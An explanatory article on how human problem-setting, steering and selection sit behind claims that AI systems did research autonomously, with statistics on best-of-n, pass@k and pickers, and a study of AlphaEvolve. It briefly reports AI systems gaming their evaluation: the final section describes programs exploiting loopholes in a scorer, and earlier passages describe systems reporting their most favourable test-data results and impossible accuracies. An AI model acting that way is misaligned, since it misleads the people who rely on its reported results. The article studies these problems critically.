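# Human selection behind claims of autonomous AI research and discovery

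## What a claim of autonomous discovery asserts, and where people enter the work

Since 2024, companies and laboratories have announced research papers, mathematical proofs, algorithms and biological findings as the work of artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these announcements describe the AI as a tool that researchers used. Others are *autonomy claims*, public statements that an AI system produced a result with little or no human contribution. For example, in September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, announced that Claude had found an unusual enzyme system in the DNA of viruses "with only high-level direction from our scientists", as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, the scientists gave the initial direction and also carried out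 the laboratory experiments. Both descriptions may be accurate, but to learn what the AI did on its own, a reader still has to find out what the direction consisted of and what else people did between the first prompt and the press release.

Many such claims involve an *AI scientist system*, which is software built on language models that carries out several stages of research, from idea to written paper. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, would reserve the name for machines that integrate most of the scientific loop, from hypothesis through experiment to revised theory, and uses the more modest term "agentic systems" for paper-writing software. Companies use "AI scientist" more loosely, and the looser sense is more practical here because their announcements are the ones that need judging.

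### The stages of an automated study

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system in enough detail to follow a study from start to finish. The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university partners, works on machine learning, where experiments typically run on a computer. A person sets the broad question by naming a subfield. The system then builds an archive of research ideas, each with a title, a rationale and an experimental plan, and discards any that are too similar to papers it finds through an academic search engine.

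The next step is the experiment. One version of the system starts from a working code template that people supply. The other writes its own code, tries many variants in a branching search and carries the best-performing one forward. For the analysis, the system takes notes after each experiment and plots the data. It then writes the paper by filling in an empty conference template section by section, and searches the literature in twenty rounds to find citations. Finally, an automated reviewer writes five separate reviews and combines them into a decision to accept or reject. A *run* is one complete execution of a system, from its starting prompt to its final output.

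The middle of the sequence differs in other fields. In mathematics, a proof replaces the experiment, and a proof assistant (a program that verifies each logical step) can do much of the reviewing, provided that somebody has stated the theorem correctly in its language. In the search for better algorithms, a *scorer* (a program that grades candidate solutions automatically) replaces both the experiment and the review. In biology and chemistry, a person or a robot has to handle the samples.

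### Where people enter

People can contribute at any of these stages, and also before the first and after the last.

| Entry point | What people do | Does the finished paper show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Problem-setting | Choose the question, the data, the tools and the test of success before a run starts | Partly; the options they passed over stay out of sight |
| Steering | Give hints, corrections or changed instructions during a run or between runs | Rarely |
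| Human selection | Choose which ideas, runs or outputs go forward, without altering them | No, unless the authors report it |
| Checking | Test whether the code, proof, data or citations are right | Only if the authors report it |
| Rewriting | Alter the text, code or argument of an output | Only by comparison with the raw output |
| Physical laboratory work | Prepare samples, run instruments, repair failed experiments | Usually |
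| Absorbed earlier work | Produce the ideas and results on which developers later train the model | Only by comparison with the earlier work |

Problem-setting is the hardest of these to remove. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, observe that researchers specified the problem, provided the dataset and defined the criteria for success in each of the well-known successes they cite, which include a drug candidate for an eye disease and millions of predicted crystal structures. Their recurring example is the solid-state battery. A generative model can propose materials with high ionic conductivity, but battery scientists decide beforehand whether the bottleneck is conductivity, stability at the interfaces or ease of manufacture. King is far more optimistic about the field but agrees that present systems mostly work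 with instruments, objectives and permitted actions that people have fixed in advance.

Steering leaves fewer traces. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort human feedback by type (evaluation, guidance or correction) and by timing (before, during or after the task). In one of their case studies, a complexity theorist wrote up a theorem with Google's Gemini 3 Pro over eight rounds of prompting. The theorist noticed missing prior work and corrected a false assumption in a lemma, but a reader of the manuscript would see only a correct lemma. A system will not necessarily request such help. Emami and colleagues gave an agent built on GPT-5-mini, a small model, a tool for questioning the user and encouraged it to seek feedback, but it used the tool once in ten research tasks.

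Human selection, unlike steering or rewriting, alters nothing, so researchers can select outputs and still make a strong-sounding claim about authorship. Yamada and colleagues report that no human modified any part of the workflow behind their submitted papers, but also that they picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage.

Checking often becomes selection, since an output that fails the check usually goes no further. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* illustrates why checking matters with a test in which Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues deliberately added noise to a dataset. A later version of The AI Scientist still reported accuracies of 95 and sometimes 100 percent, which the noise had made impossible. Descriptions of human rewriting are usually vague. Undark describes papers by Carl, a system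 from the company Autoscience Institute, as written "with varying levels of human input", which could mean repairing a reference or adding a new argument.

Laboratory work can be automated. Adam, the robotic system that King and colleagues built to study yeast genes, planned and physically carried out its own experiments within a narrow domain. Most newer language-model systems in biology cannot carry out physical experiments, so people do the laboratory work.

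Absorbed work differs from the other human contributions because the people who did it may never have heard of the project. Emami and colleagues cite an expert review by Gupta and Pruthi (2025) that found noticeable plagiarism in 36% of papers generated by language models and AI scientist systems. Bisht and colleagues argue that the published literature, which these systems absorb, leaves out failed attempts and unwritten laboratory know-how. This would explain why a system can draw on a wide literature and still depend on a chemist to say that a particular synthesis never works.

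Two counts help readers reconstruct the human selection behind a result. The *attempt count* is the number of problems, ideas or runs tried, including those that failed. The *selection count* records how many candidates remained after each stage and who or what removed the rest. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, read the full papers behind 24 research systems and looked for such disclosures. For 21 systems they found at least one stated point where people entered the work, for 16 a stated policy for selecting results, and for only nine the random seeds or execution traces that would help an outsider reproduce a run. These figures are rough. A second coder, working from abstracts, agreed with the first on selection disclosure in only six of ten sampled cases.

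### An invented example

Two researchers at an imaginary company want a paper on how small language models solve arithmetic word problems. They choose the topic, a dataset and a measure of accuracy, and their AI scientist system proposes 200 ideas. The researchers read the list in an afternoon and keep ten. The system runs each idea twice, and all twenty runs fail, because the code tests the model on questions that were already in its training data. One researcher adds a one-sentence instruction forbidding this. The system then runs each idea five times and produces fifty complete drafts. The researchers read the code behind them, discard 44 for programming errors, and send the most interesting of the remaining six to a conference without editing it.

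It would be true to announce that an AI wrote every sentence of this paper, but people chose the question, rescued the project with one added instruction, and made every cut from the first ideas to the final submission. The project took seventy runs. People narrowed 200 ideas to ten, then fifty drafts to six, and then those six to one. The paper includes neither the number of runs nor these selection figures.

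### Three claims under one headline

"AI writes research paper on its own" can mean that the system did this once, that a known share of its runs on a specified kind of problem produces work of this quality, or that the system could have recognised the good result without people. Announcements seldom specify which meaning is intended, and readers tend to infer all three.

If the paper in the example is sound, it shows that the system succeeded once. It gives almost no information about how often the system succeeds, because the same text could have come from one run or seven thousand, and even a weak system will occasionally succeed given enough attempts. Dividing one paper by seventy runs would not give the rate either, since the five drafts that were set aside may have been just as good, and people had already picked the idea behind every run. Measuring a rate requires fixing the problems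 and the standard beforehand and then grading every output. Yamada and colleagues report that one of their three submissions scored above the bar at a conference workshop, and they conclude that the system does not yet meet workshop standards consistently. People had already selected those three papers, so the results could hardly support a stronger claim.

A system's ability to recognize its good drafts is separate from how often it produces them. Suppose the system had ranked its fifty drafts before the researchers read them. If it ranked the draft they eventually chose first, their reading added little. If it ranked that draft thirty-first, the system on its own would have submitted a different one, most likely one of the 44 with broken code. The published paper would be the same in either case. Knowing how often the system writes good drafts would not help, because a system that writes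 two in fifty and cannot tell which they are will pick a good one 4% of the time on its own. A system can also succeed rarely but recognize its successes reliably. A proof search may fail a thousand times and still return only valid proofs if a proof assistant checks its output.

Yamada and colleagues argue that without their filtering, the system would have produced the same papers in the same form, only alongside others and at a greater total cost. This is a correct defence of the claim that the system can produce such a paper, but somebody would then have had to find the good papers in a larger pile. Their automated reviewer is the obvious candidate. On conference papers from 2025, it had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) of 66%, the same as human reviewers in an earlier consistency study. However, it accepted 52% of the papers that the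 conference had rejected, against 17% for the humans, and this kind of error matters most when most of the drafts are weak.

### Why recognition matters for oversight

Picking one draft out of fifty requires evaluative judgement about which result is correct, new and worth having. Ding and colleagues separate judgement from execution for this reason, and note that a system can automate research tasks without automating scientific judgement. As long as a system needs people to choose among its outputs, nobody has grounds to trust it to judge its own research, however good its best output is.

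This becomes pressing when the research is about AI safety, because one leading proposal is to let AI agents do a growing share of the work of making their successors safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. It argues that some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding which research directions deserve resources, are also hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Human selection therefore doesn't guarantee good choices, and agents trained on human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

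Several groups have directly tested whether models can recognize good research ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance and an estimated 77% for a human colleague. The model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, and the test measures agreement with expert opinion, not how the projects turned out.

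*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) came closer to measuring outcomes. Six models proposed small experiments based on recent papers and ranked them in advance, and a separate agent then attempted all 415, including those ranked last. An ordinary announcement of a discovery doesn't include this comparison with the rejected options. The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that they beat taking whichever experiment the model had written down first. The auditors were also language models, which weakens the test somewhat. Generating more proposals does not seem to make up for this. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 machine proposals with the directions that human researchers took, and enlarging the pool of proposals up to seventeenfold still left it well below the human level.

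However, models may well be able to learn to recognise good research, at least where scores or citations exist to learn from. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that a small model, after training on pairs of ideas with known benchmark results, picked the better idea 77.1% of the time. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), a model trained on citation records learned to predict which papers would have impact, including in fields it had not seen. Neither result shows that any particular AI scientist system had this ability when its makers chose which paper to announce. Companies also seem cautious in practice. Kanke cites an assessment by the evaluation organisation METR that found no evidence of agents setting research agendas or making budget decisions at four leading laboratories.

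A scorer can select results in place of people. Anthropic has built automated researchers that try to repair one safety failure at a time, and benchmarks are used to test whether each repair works. People then exercise their judgement earlier, when they choose the benchmarks and set the rule that rejects any repair that noticeably damages the model's general abilities.

The prominent autonomy claims of 2024 to 2026 differ mainly in where selection happens. In evolutionary code search, a language model rewrites programs and a scorer keeps the better versions. With AI-written papers, the system produces a manuscript and human peer reviewers judge it. In mathematics, models attempt open problems, and experts or proof assistants check the proofs. In laboratory discovery, models search data and propose hypotheses or experiments, and people do much of the testing in the lab.

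## Working out what one selected success shows

Suppose an imaginary AI scientist system writes a good paper in 5% of its runs, and its makers run it twenty times. Each run fails with probability 0.95. If the runs are independent, all twenty fail with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one good paper. In general, with a success rate of p per run and n independent runs, the chance of at least one success is

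1 − (1 − p)^n

At 5% per run, the makers need 14 runs for better than even odds and 59 runs for a 95% chance.

Suppose a reader thinks the makers are equally likely to have this weak system or a strong one that succeeds in half of its runs. If the makers ran their system once and got a good paper, the strong system is ten times as likely to be the explanation, and the reader should be 91% confident that they have it. If they ran it twenty times and got at least one good paper, the reader should be only 61% confident, because the strong system would almost certainly have managed that, but the weak one would have managed it 64% of the time. A reader who doesn't know the number of runs can't tell which figure applies.

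Researchers who test AI agents (systems that work through a task in many steps, using tools) have a name for the chance that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds: pass@k. The ordinary single-attempt rate is pass@1. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the unbiased way to estimate pass@k from N attempts with C successes, which is to take every possible group of k attempts and find the share with at least one success:

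1 − (N−C choose k) / (N choose k)

With two successes in twenty attempts, pass@5 comes to 45%. A gap between pass@1 and pass@k means the system can produce a solution but doesn't do so consistently.

### The best of n outputs

*Best-of-n* means producing n outputs and reporting only the best one. When quality is a matter of degree, this raises the reported score even if no output clearly succeeds or fails. The highest of n scores falls below x only when all n do. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, this happens with probability Φ(x)^n, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single score falls below x. The average highest score can be calculated from this formula.

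| Outputs produced | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

In a second invented case, referees give a system's drafts an average of 4 points, with a standard deviation of 1. The best of twenty drafts will score about 5.9. A rival system averages 5 points with a standard deviation of 0.3, and its best of twenty will score about 5.6. Anyone who compares only the best drafts will prefer the first system, although its average draft scores a point lower. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, contains a real case. An Opus model and a Qwen model had the same best score, 0.80, but the Qwen model's scores varied so much from run to run that its best was not reproducible.

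The highest score also tends to be a lucky one. If half the variance in the invented scores comes from the referees' moods and tastes, a fresh panel would give the winning 5.9-point draft only about 4.9. An AI scientist system can make the same mistake without human help. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) warns that such systems can quickly try many candidates on the test data and report the most favourable, which inflates their results.

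Choosing the best run can inflate even a benchmark score over hundreds of tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve configurations of coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. The gap between the highest and lowest of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across configurations, and standard deviations could exceed 1.5 points even at the setting meant to remove randomness. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, reporting the best of ten runs would add about 2.3 points on average, roughly the size of many claimed improvements. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against choosing the best run after looking at the results. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites Bjarnason and colleagues' estimate that detecting a true gain of two points takes about nine runs, and a gain of one point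 about 36.

### What the picker adds

The 64% in the first example is the chance that at least one of the twenty papers is good. A paper picked at random has only a 5% chance of being good, no matter how many papers there are.

Suppose instead that a picker passes 80% of good papers and 10% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 papers, 50 are good and 950 are bad. The picker passes 40 of the good ones and 95 of the bad ones, so 40 of the 135 that pass are good, or about 30%. The odds give the same result, since they start at 1 to 19 and a good paper is eight times as likely to pass as a bad one, which makes them 8 to 19. The rise from 5% to about 30% is due entirely to the picker, because the system has not changed.

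If the makers announce one of the papers that passed, chosen at random, they announce a good paper in about 28% of such projects (in about 5% the picker passes nothing). A perfect picker would raise this to 64%, the share of projects that produce at least one good paper. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) distinguishes coverage, whether a correct output exists among those produced, from precision, whether anyone can identify it. Producing 200 papers instead of twenty raises coverage to nearly 100%, but a paper that passes this picker is still good only 30% of the time. Rejecting more of the bad papers helps far more. A picker who passes 1% of them instead of 10% raises the 30% to 81%, whereas one who recognises every good paper but still passes 10% of the bad ones raises it only to 34%.

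### Proof checkers, AI judges and experts

A proof checker comes closest to the perfect picker. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that it accepts no invalid proofs, and that if it wrongly rejects a valid one, the system can try again. However, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of 68 open conjectures, Adamczewski and Bloom used software to translate some into the proof assistant's language, and Bloom reviewed each of those translations.

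Software tests are a weaker check. Stroebl and colleagues had models write short programs, accepted those that passed the standard tests, and then ran more thorough hidden tests on them. The weaker the model, the more of its accepted programs turned out to be wrong. The 10% pass rate for bad outputs in the picker example therefore depends on the system as well as the picker, and will probably be higher for a weak system. When they penalized wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because further attempts mainly added wrong programs that happened to pass the standard tests.

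AI judges vary widely. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) tested several on separating research ideas that reviewers had scored in the top quarter from those in the bottom quarter. The best judge, built on Claude 3.5, was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human reviewers did little better, agreeing with a separate group of reviewers 56.1% of the time. If those rates carried over to the invented papers, the AI judge would raise the share of good picks from 5% to 5.7%, and the human reviewers would raise it to 6.3%.

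Training can improve the judge. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could predict which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks. Off-the-shelf models did no better than guessing, but a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a tool for finding papers was right 77% of the time. It also clearly beat 25 human experts on ideas about language processing. If 5% of papers were good, a judge that passed 77% of the good ones and 23% of the bad ones would raise the share of good papers to 15% among those it passed. Such a judge may still be useless for deciding whether a question was worth asking.

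*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* also measured what a human picker added to an AI system's output. Reviewers scored ideas written by human researchers, ideas generated and ranked by the AI system, and ideas a human expert picked from the same AI pool. The system's picks scored 0.24 points above the human ideas overall, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.36). The expert's picks scored 0.66 points above them (p = 0.01). A claim that AI ideas beat those of human researchers overall would therefore have had statistical support only when a person did the picking. The study's main finding, that the AI ideas were more novel, held whether the system or the expert picked them. The published comparison tests each group of AI ideas against the human ideas but doesn't test the two AI groups against each other, so the size of the expert's contribution is uncertain.

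### When selection belongs to the system

Selection should count as part of the system if it is automatic, the makers fixed it before the outputs existed, and it happens every time anyone runs the system. The twenty candidates and the choice among them then make up one run, and the success rate is that of the whole procedure. If a person reads the outputs and decides which one goes forward, the selection is human work.

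The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, led to a dispute over this. Google and OpenAI announced that their models had solved five of the six problems, a gold-medal score. Google's system explored several solutions in parallel before answering. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl compared the use of best-of-n by such models to several students working separately and submitting only their best solution. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a blog post, counters that AI systems can run many processes at once in the real world, so it is fair to credit them with that ability. By the rule above, the blog post is right about autonomy, provided that no employee read the candidates. Riehl's objection still applies to the comparison with students, who each had one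 attempt. The olympiad's president said that the organisation could not validate how much computing was used or whether people had been involved, so outsiders could not settle whether the systems had worked alone.

Many projects combine selection by programs with selection by people. If a program ranks fifty drafts and a researcher chooses among its top five, the selection count should list both cuts. If researchers try three ranking programs and keep the one whose winner they like, they are again making the selection themselves. Writing the scoring program counts as problem-setting, which matters most in evolutionary code search.

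### When twenty runs are fewer than twenty chances

The formula assumes that runs are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is seldom true of research. Suppose 10% of ideas are sound, and a run based on a sound idea succeeds half the time, while a run based on an unsound idea always fails. Each run still has a 5% chance of success. Twenty runs on twenty different ideas have the 64% chance of at least one success that the formula gives. Twenty runs spread evenly over four ideas have a 33% chance, and twenty runs on a single idea have a 10% chance.

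Language models repeat their ideas. Of the 4,000 ideas per topic generated for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, all but 200 were near-duplicates of earlier ones. Starting a fresh session doesn't solve this. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that when Claude was independently asked 300 times for a novel combination of research elements, it included the same technique, sparse autoencoders, in 43% of its answers. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that separate sessions with a model produce less varied product ideas than separate people do.

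Problems also differ in difficulty. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) handles this by applying the formula to each problem and averaging the results. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) finds that the gain from many attempts depends on the distribution of problems with success rates close to zero. The effect is large in recent tests of agents. In the table, the coding results come from Bjarnason and colleagues, the operations research results (on one group of 32 tasks) from *ORAgentBench* (2026), and the computer-use results from *cua-speedrun* (2026). The last column applies the simple formula to the single-attempt rate.

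| Agent and tasks | One attempt | At least one success, measured | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, coding | 34.4% | 52.9% in five attempts | 87.9% |
| Devstral-2, coding | 63.5% | 76.2% in five attempts | 99.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, operations research | 39.6% | 56.3% in three attempts | 78.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, computer use | 87.2% | 88.0% in five attempts | over 99.9% |

GPT-6 Astra gained almost nothing from extra attempts because nearly every task had the same outcome each time. DeepSWE-preview gained much more, but it solved only 15.5% of the tasks on every one of its five attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of tasks solved at least once and the share solved every time, alongside a single-attempt success rate averaged over several runs.

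Success rates can also vary this widely between open research problems. Adamczewski and Bloom repeatedly tried a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra on their conjectures, varying the budget and the agent's configuration. It resolved one conjecture in six of six attempts and another in four of four, while 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures produced nothing. Repeating a successful run therefore tests how reliable the system is on that problem, but predicting how it would do on the next one requires knowing about its failures on others.

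### Very few trials

One success in twenty independent runs suggests a rate of 5%, but true rates from about 1% to 24% are reasonably compatible with it. That range is a 95% Wilson interval, a standard method for success-or-failure counts. The textbook method based on the normal distribution would give −5% to 15%, which includes impossible values. For this reason, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also found that Wilson intervals and Jeffreys intervals, a Bayesian method, performed best on simulated pass-or-fail data. The AI Scientist had one success in three workshop submissions, which is compatible with rates from 6% to 79%, even before allowing for human selection.

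Deciding when to stop can also bias the reported success rate. If many teams each ran the 5% system until it first succeeded, then reported one success divided by the number of runs, their reported rates would average about 16%. The average is that high because the few teams that succeed on the first or second run report 100% or 50%.

### Selection through announcement

Selection can also happen when no team chooses among its own attempts. Suppose fifty teams each try an open problem once, with a 2% chance of success each. There is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, and any team that does can truthfully announce that its system solved the problem on the first attempt. Its attempt count won't include the other 49 attempts, because other teams made them.

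In a post that *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces, the mathematician Terence Tao described an olympiad version of this selection, in which a team leader silently withdraws from the competition if the students find no satisfactory solution. Tao (2026) made the same point about research, arguing that users and companies have little incentive to report failures and that the failures they do report spread less widely. He praised a public database that recorded both the successes and the failures of AI attempts on the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, and put the true success rate then at one or two percent. With over 600 problems open, even that rate yields several announcements.

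Scientists have long known this as publication bias. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) lists the remedies they developed, including trial registries and preregistration (publishing a study's plan before collecting data). Adamczewski and Bloom applied a similar remedy by fixing their 68 conjectures in advance and reporting the result for every one. With one attempt per conjecture and a fixed budget, GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and four other models resolved none. Including all further attempts raised GPT-6 Astra's total to five. If they had announced only that five conjectures were resolved, the announcement would have been true, but readers could not have worked out the single-attempt success rate of 3%.

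### Four questions for any announcement

1. **How many attempts did the team make?** The count should include attempts with earlier versions of the system. It should also separate repeated attempts on the winning problem from attempts on other problems, since the two measure different things.
2. **Who picked?** The answer may be a person at one stage and a program at the next. A team that describes the final choice as automatic may still have chosen by hand which ideas reached that stage.
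3. **By what criterion?** Another group can apply "the proof checker accepts it" and get the same answer, but it can't apply "the most promising". For a criterion that involves judgement, the most useful figure is how often the picker passes outputs that are known to be bad.
4. **Did the team fix the criterion before seeing the outputs?** Suppose a worthless method has a 5% chance of looking successful on any one measure. If the team would have announced success on any of ten independent measures, that chance rises to 40%. A dated plan that names the measure rules this out.

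## Checking who set the problem and the scoring: evolutionary code search

In evolutionary code search, a scorer chooses among candidate programs, so no person picks among them during a run. People choose the problem and write the scorer beforehand, and afterwards they interpret the result or change the setup and run it again. A claim that such a system is autonomous therefore depends mainly on how much people contributed before and after each run.

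### How the search works

The best-documented system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, introduce the method with a puzzle about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The goal is to join 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. A search would go like this:

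1. A person writes a simple starting program that draws a graph, and marks the parts of the code that the system may change.
2. The person writes a scorer, which runs a program, counts the lines in its graph and subtracts a penalty for any triangle or four-line loop.
3. The system takes a high-scoring program from its database and puts it into a prompt, together with other earlier programs and their scores.
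4. A language model proposes changes to the code.
5. The scorer grades the new program, and the system adds it to the database.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat, typically for thousands of proposals.

The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the top scorers, so the search doesn't commit to one approach too early. The person can also add equations, research papers or written advice to the prompt, according to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025).

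When they wanted the best possible object, Georgiev and colleagues evolved programs that search for it rather than programs that build it directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to a language model can then start a low-compute search through millions of candidates.

The programs that the scorer rejects are all part of a single run, but the number of runs still needs to be counted. Georgiev and colleagues ran the search on one problem 170 times just to measure how computing power affects the speed of discovery.

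### How many problems the teams tried

Google DeepMind's earlier system, FunSearch (December 2023), evolved a single function of ten to twenty lines and needed millions of samples from a small language model. Its best-known results are better rules for packing items into bins and new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to find the most points in a finite grid with no three in a line. These two successes don't show how often FunSearch succeeds. People chose the problems and fixed the form of the function that it could change.

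The AlphaEvolve paper comes closer to giving one. The team assembled more than 50 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of them, beat it on about 20%, and fell short on the remaining 5% or so. Novikov and colleagues call the set "curated", so these percentages describe problems that people chose for the system.

Novikov and colleagues note that many of the matched constructions are probably already optimal, in which case nobody could have beaten them. The improvements vary in size. One bound moved from 0.380926 to 0.380924, while the outer edge in a hexagon-packing problem shrank from 4.000 to 3.942, and both count equally toward the 20%.

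For the follow-up study, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner took 67 problems from the mathematical literature, some already solved. They write that AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several, and did not reach it in others. They set out to report every problem they tried, including those they attempted only briefly. This makes the study much more informative than a list of successes, although "most" and "several" are hard to convert into a rate.

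### What the experts changed

Georgiev and colleagues had to design scorers that gave useful feedback. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. A scorer that only counts touching cylinders gives no credit for small changes in the right direction. The team based the score on distances instead, and the search did better. When they wanted a general formula, they sometimes showed AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions for small cases only, because less data encouraged simpler ideas.

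The effect of advice is clearest in an experiment on Nikodym sets. A set of points in a finite grid is a Nikodym set if every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Mathematicians want these sets to be small. In a q-by-q grid where q is the square of a prime, earlier work had shown how to leave out about q^(3/2) of the q² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found only sets that left out on the order of q log q points. When the researchers repeated the experiment and told AlphaEvolve that q^(3/2) was possible, it immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually reached the full amount.

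For q = 10,201, q^(3/2) is about 1,030,000 and q log q is about 94,000, so one true sentence made a difference of roughly a factor of ten at that size, ignoring constants. That sentence came from human mathematics, and a reader who saw only the final construction could not tell that the system had needed it.

People also contributed after the search ended. The next table covers Nikodym sets and the related Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. Deep Think and AlphaProof are other Google systems. Deep Think is for reasoning in ordinary language, and AlphaProof is for writing proofs that a computer can check.

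| Problem | What AlphaEvolve found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Kakeya sets, three dimensions | Constructions slightly smaller than the best known | Deep Think wrote proofs, and AlphaProof turned one into a machine-checked proof |
| Kakeya sets, four and five dimensions | Constructions that refined the minor terms of the best known formula | Deep Think wrote proofs, and the mathematicians checked them by hand |
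| Nikodym sets, three dimensions | A promising but complicated construction | The mathematicians simplified it by hand and found a better one, which Tao wrote up separately |

The four-dimensional Kakeya construction turned out to be identical to a published one except for a three-dimensional slice. The team had not given AlphaEvolve that publication, but its language models may have been trained on it.

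The paper's abstract presents AlphaEvolve as a tool for "autonomously discovering novel mathematical constructions". But according to its conclusions, AlphaEvolve always performed much better when an expert in the particular problem used it, and the best results generally came from combining human expertise with computation. The search was autonomous once it started, but readers could easily take the abstract to mean more autonomy than that.

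### A worked example: 48 multiplications

The ordinary way of multiplying two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Cutting each 4×4 matrix into four 2×2 blocks and using his method both on the blocks and within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48.

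The saving grows with matrix size because the same method works on blocks within blocks. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices this way involves five levels of blocks, so the number of multiplications falls by about 10%, from 49^5 (about 282 million) to 48^5 (about 255 million).

Mathematicians had done much of the problem-setting decades earlier. They already knew that each such method corresponds to a way of splitting a certain three-dimensional array of numbers into simple pieces, with one multiplication per piece. This turns an open-ended search for a method into a search for the split with the fewest pieces, which a program can count.

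Novikov and colleagues chose which matrix sizes to attempt and supplied a standard optimisation program as the starting point. Their scorer ran each evolved program from several random starting values. It recorded the lowest number of pieces the program reached and how often it did so, so a program could score higher by becoming more reliable even if it set no record. The scorer rounded every entry to the nearest whole or half number to exclude tiny numerical errors. The team also prompted the language model to aim for such entries.

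AlphaEvolve then made extensive changes to the optimiser, the starting values and the measure of error. The researchers count 15 mutations, a small fraction of the thousands of proposals that a search typically uses. The 4×4 result came from the simple starting program. For some other matrix sizes, the team got better results by adding its own ideas to the starting program, so the human contribution varies between rows of the same results table.

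Novikov and colleagues present the result as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years. The qualification "in this setting" is needed because, as they acknowledge, people already had methods with fewer than 49 multiplications that don't extend to larger matrices. An earlier DeepMind system had reached 47, but only for arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1. The new method works for complex numbers, which include the square root of −1, so it also works for ordinary numbers.

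Even with these qualifications, the claim to be first looks doubtful. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) notes that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result in November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve. He used a numerical method called nonlinear least squares. The paper cites later work finding that the two algorithms are not equivalent, so AlphaEvolve did not simply reproduce Kaporin's. AlphaEvolve may well have found its algorithm independently without being the first to reach 48 multiplications.

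Dumas and colleagues also improved the result. They found a change of coordinates that removes the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's method, leaving only fractions. They describe this as a crucial first step towards showing that such methods are practical. They then reduced the number of additions, which AlphaEvolve's scorer had left out because it counted only multiplications. A naive program for their version needs 1,216 additions and other simple operations, and they cut this to 315. AlphaEvolve had solved the problem it was scored on, but people had to do further work on the problem that most users of matrix multiplication care about.

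### When a program exploits the scorer

A scorer checks only the conditions its author thought to include. Suppose the problem is to find a function that never falls below zero, but the scorer checks its value at only 1,000 points. A program can then score well with a function that dips below zero between those points. Georgiev and colleagues ran into this kind of loophole and others where the scorer relied on answers from a cheap, unreliable language model.

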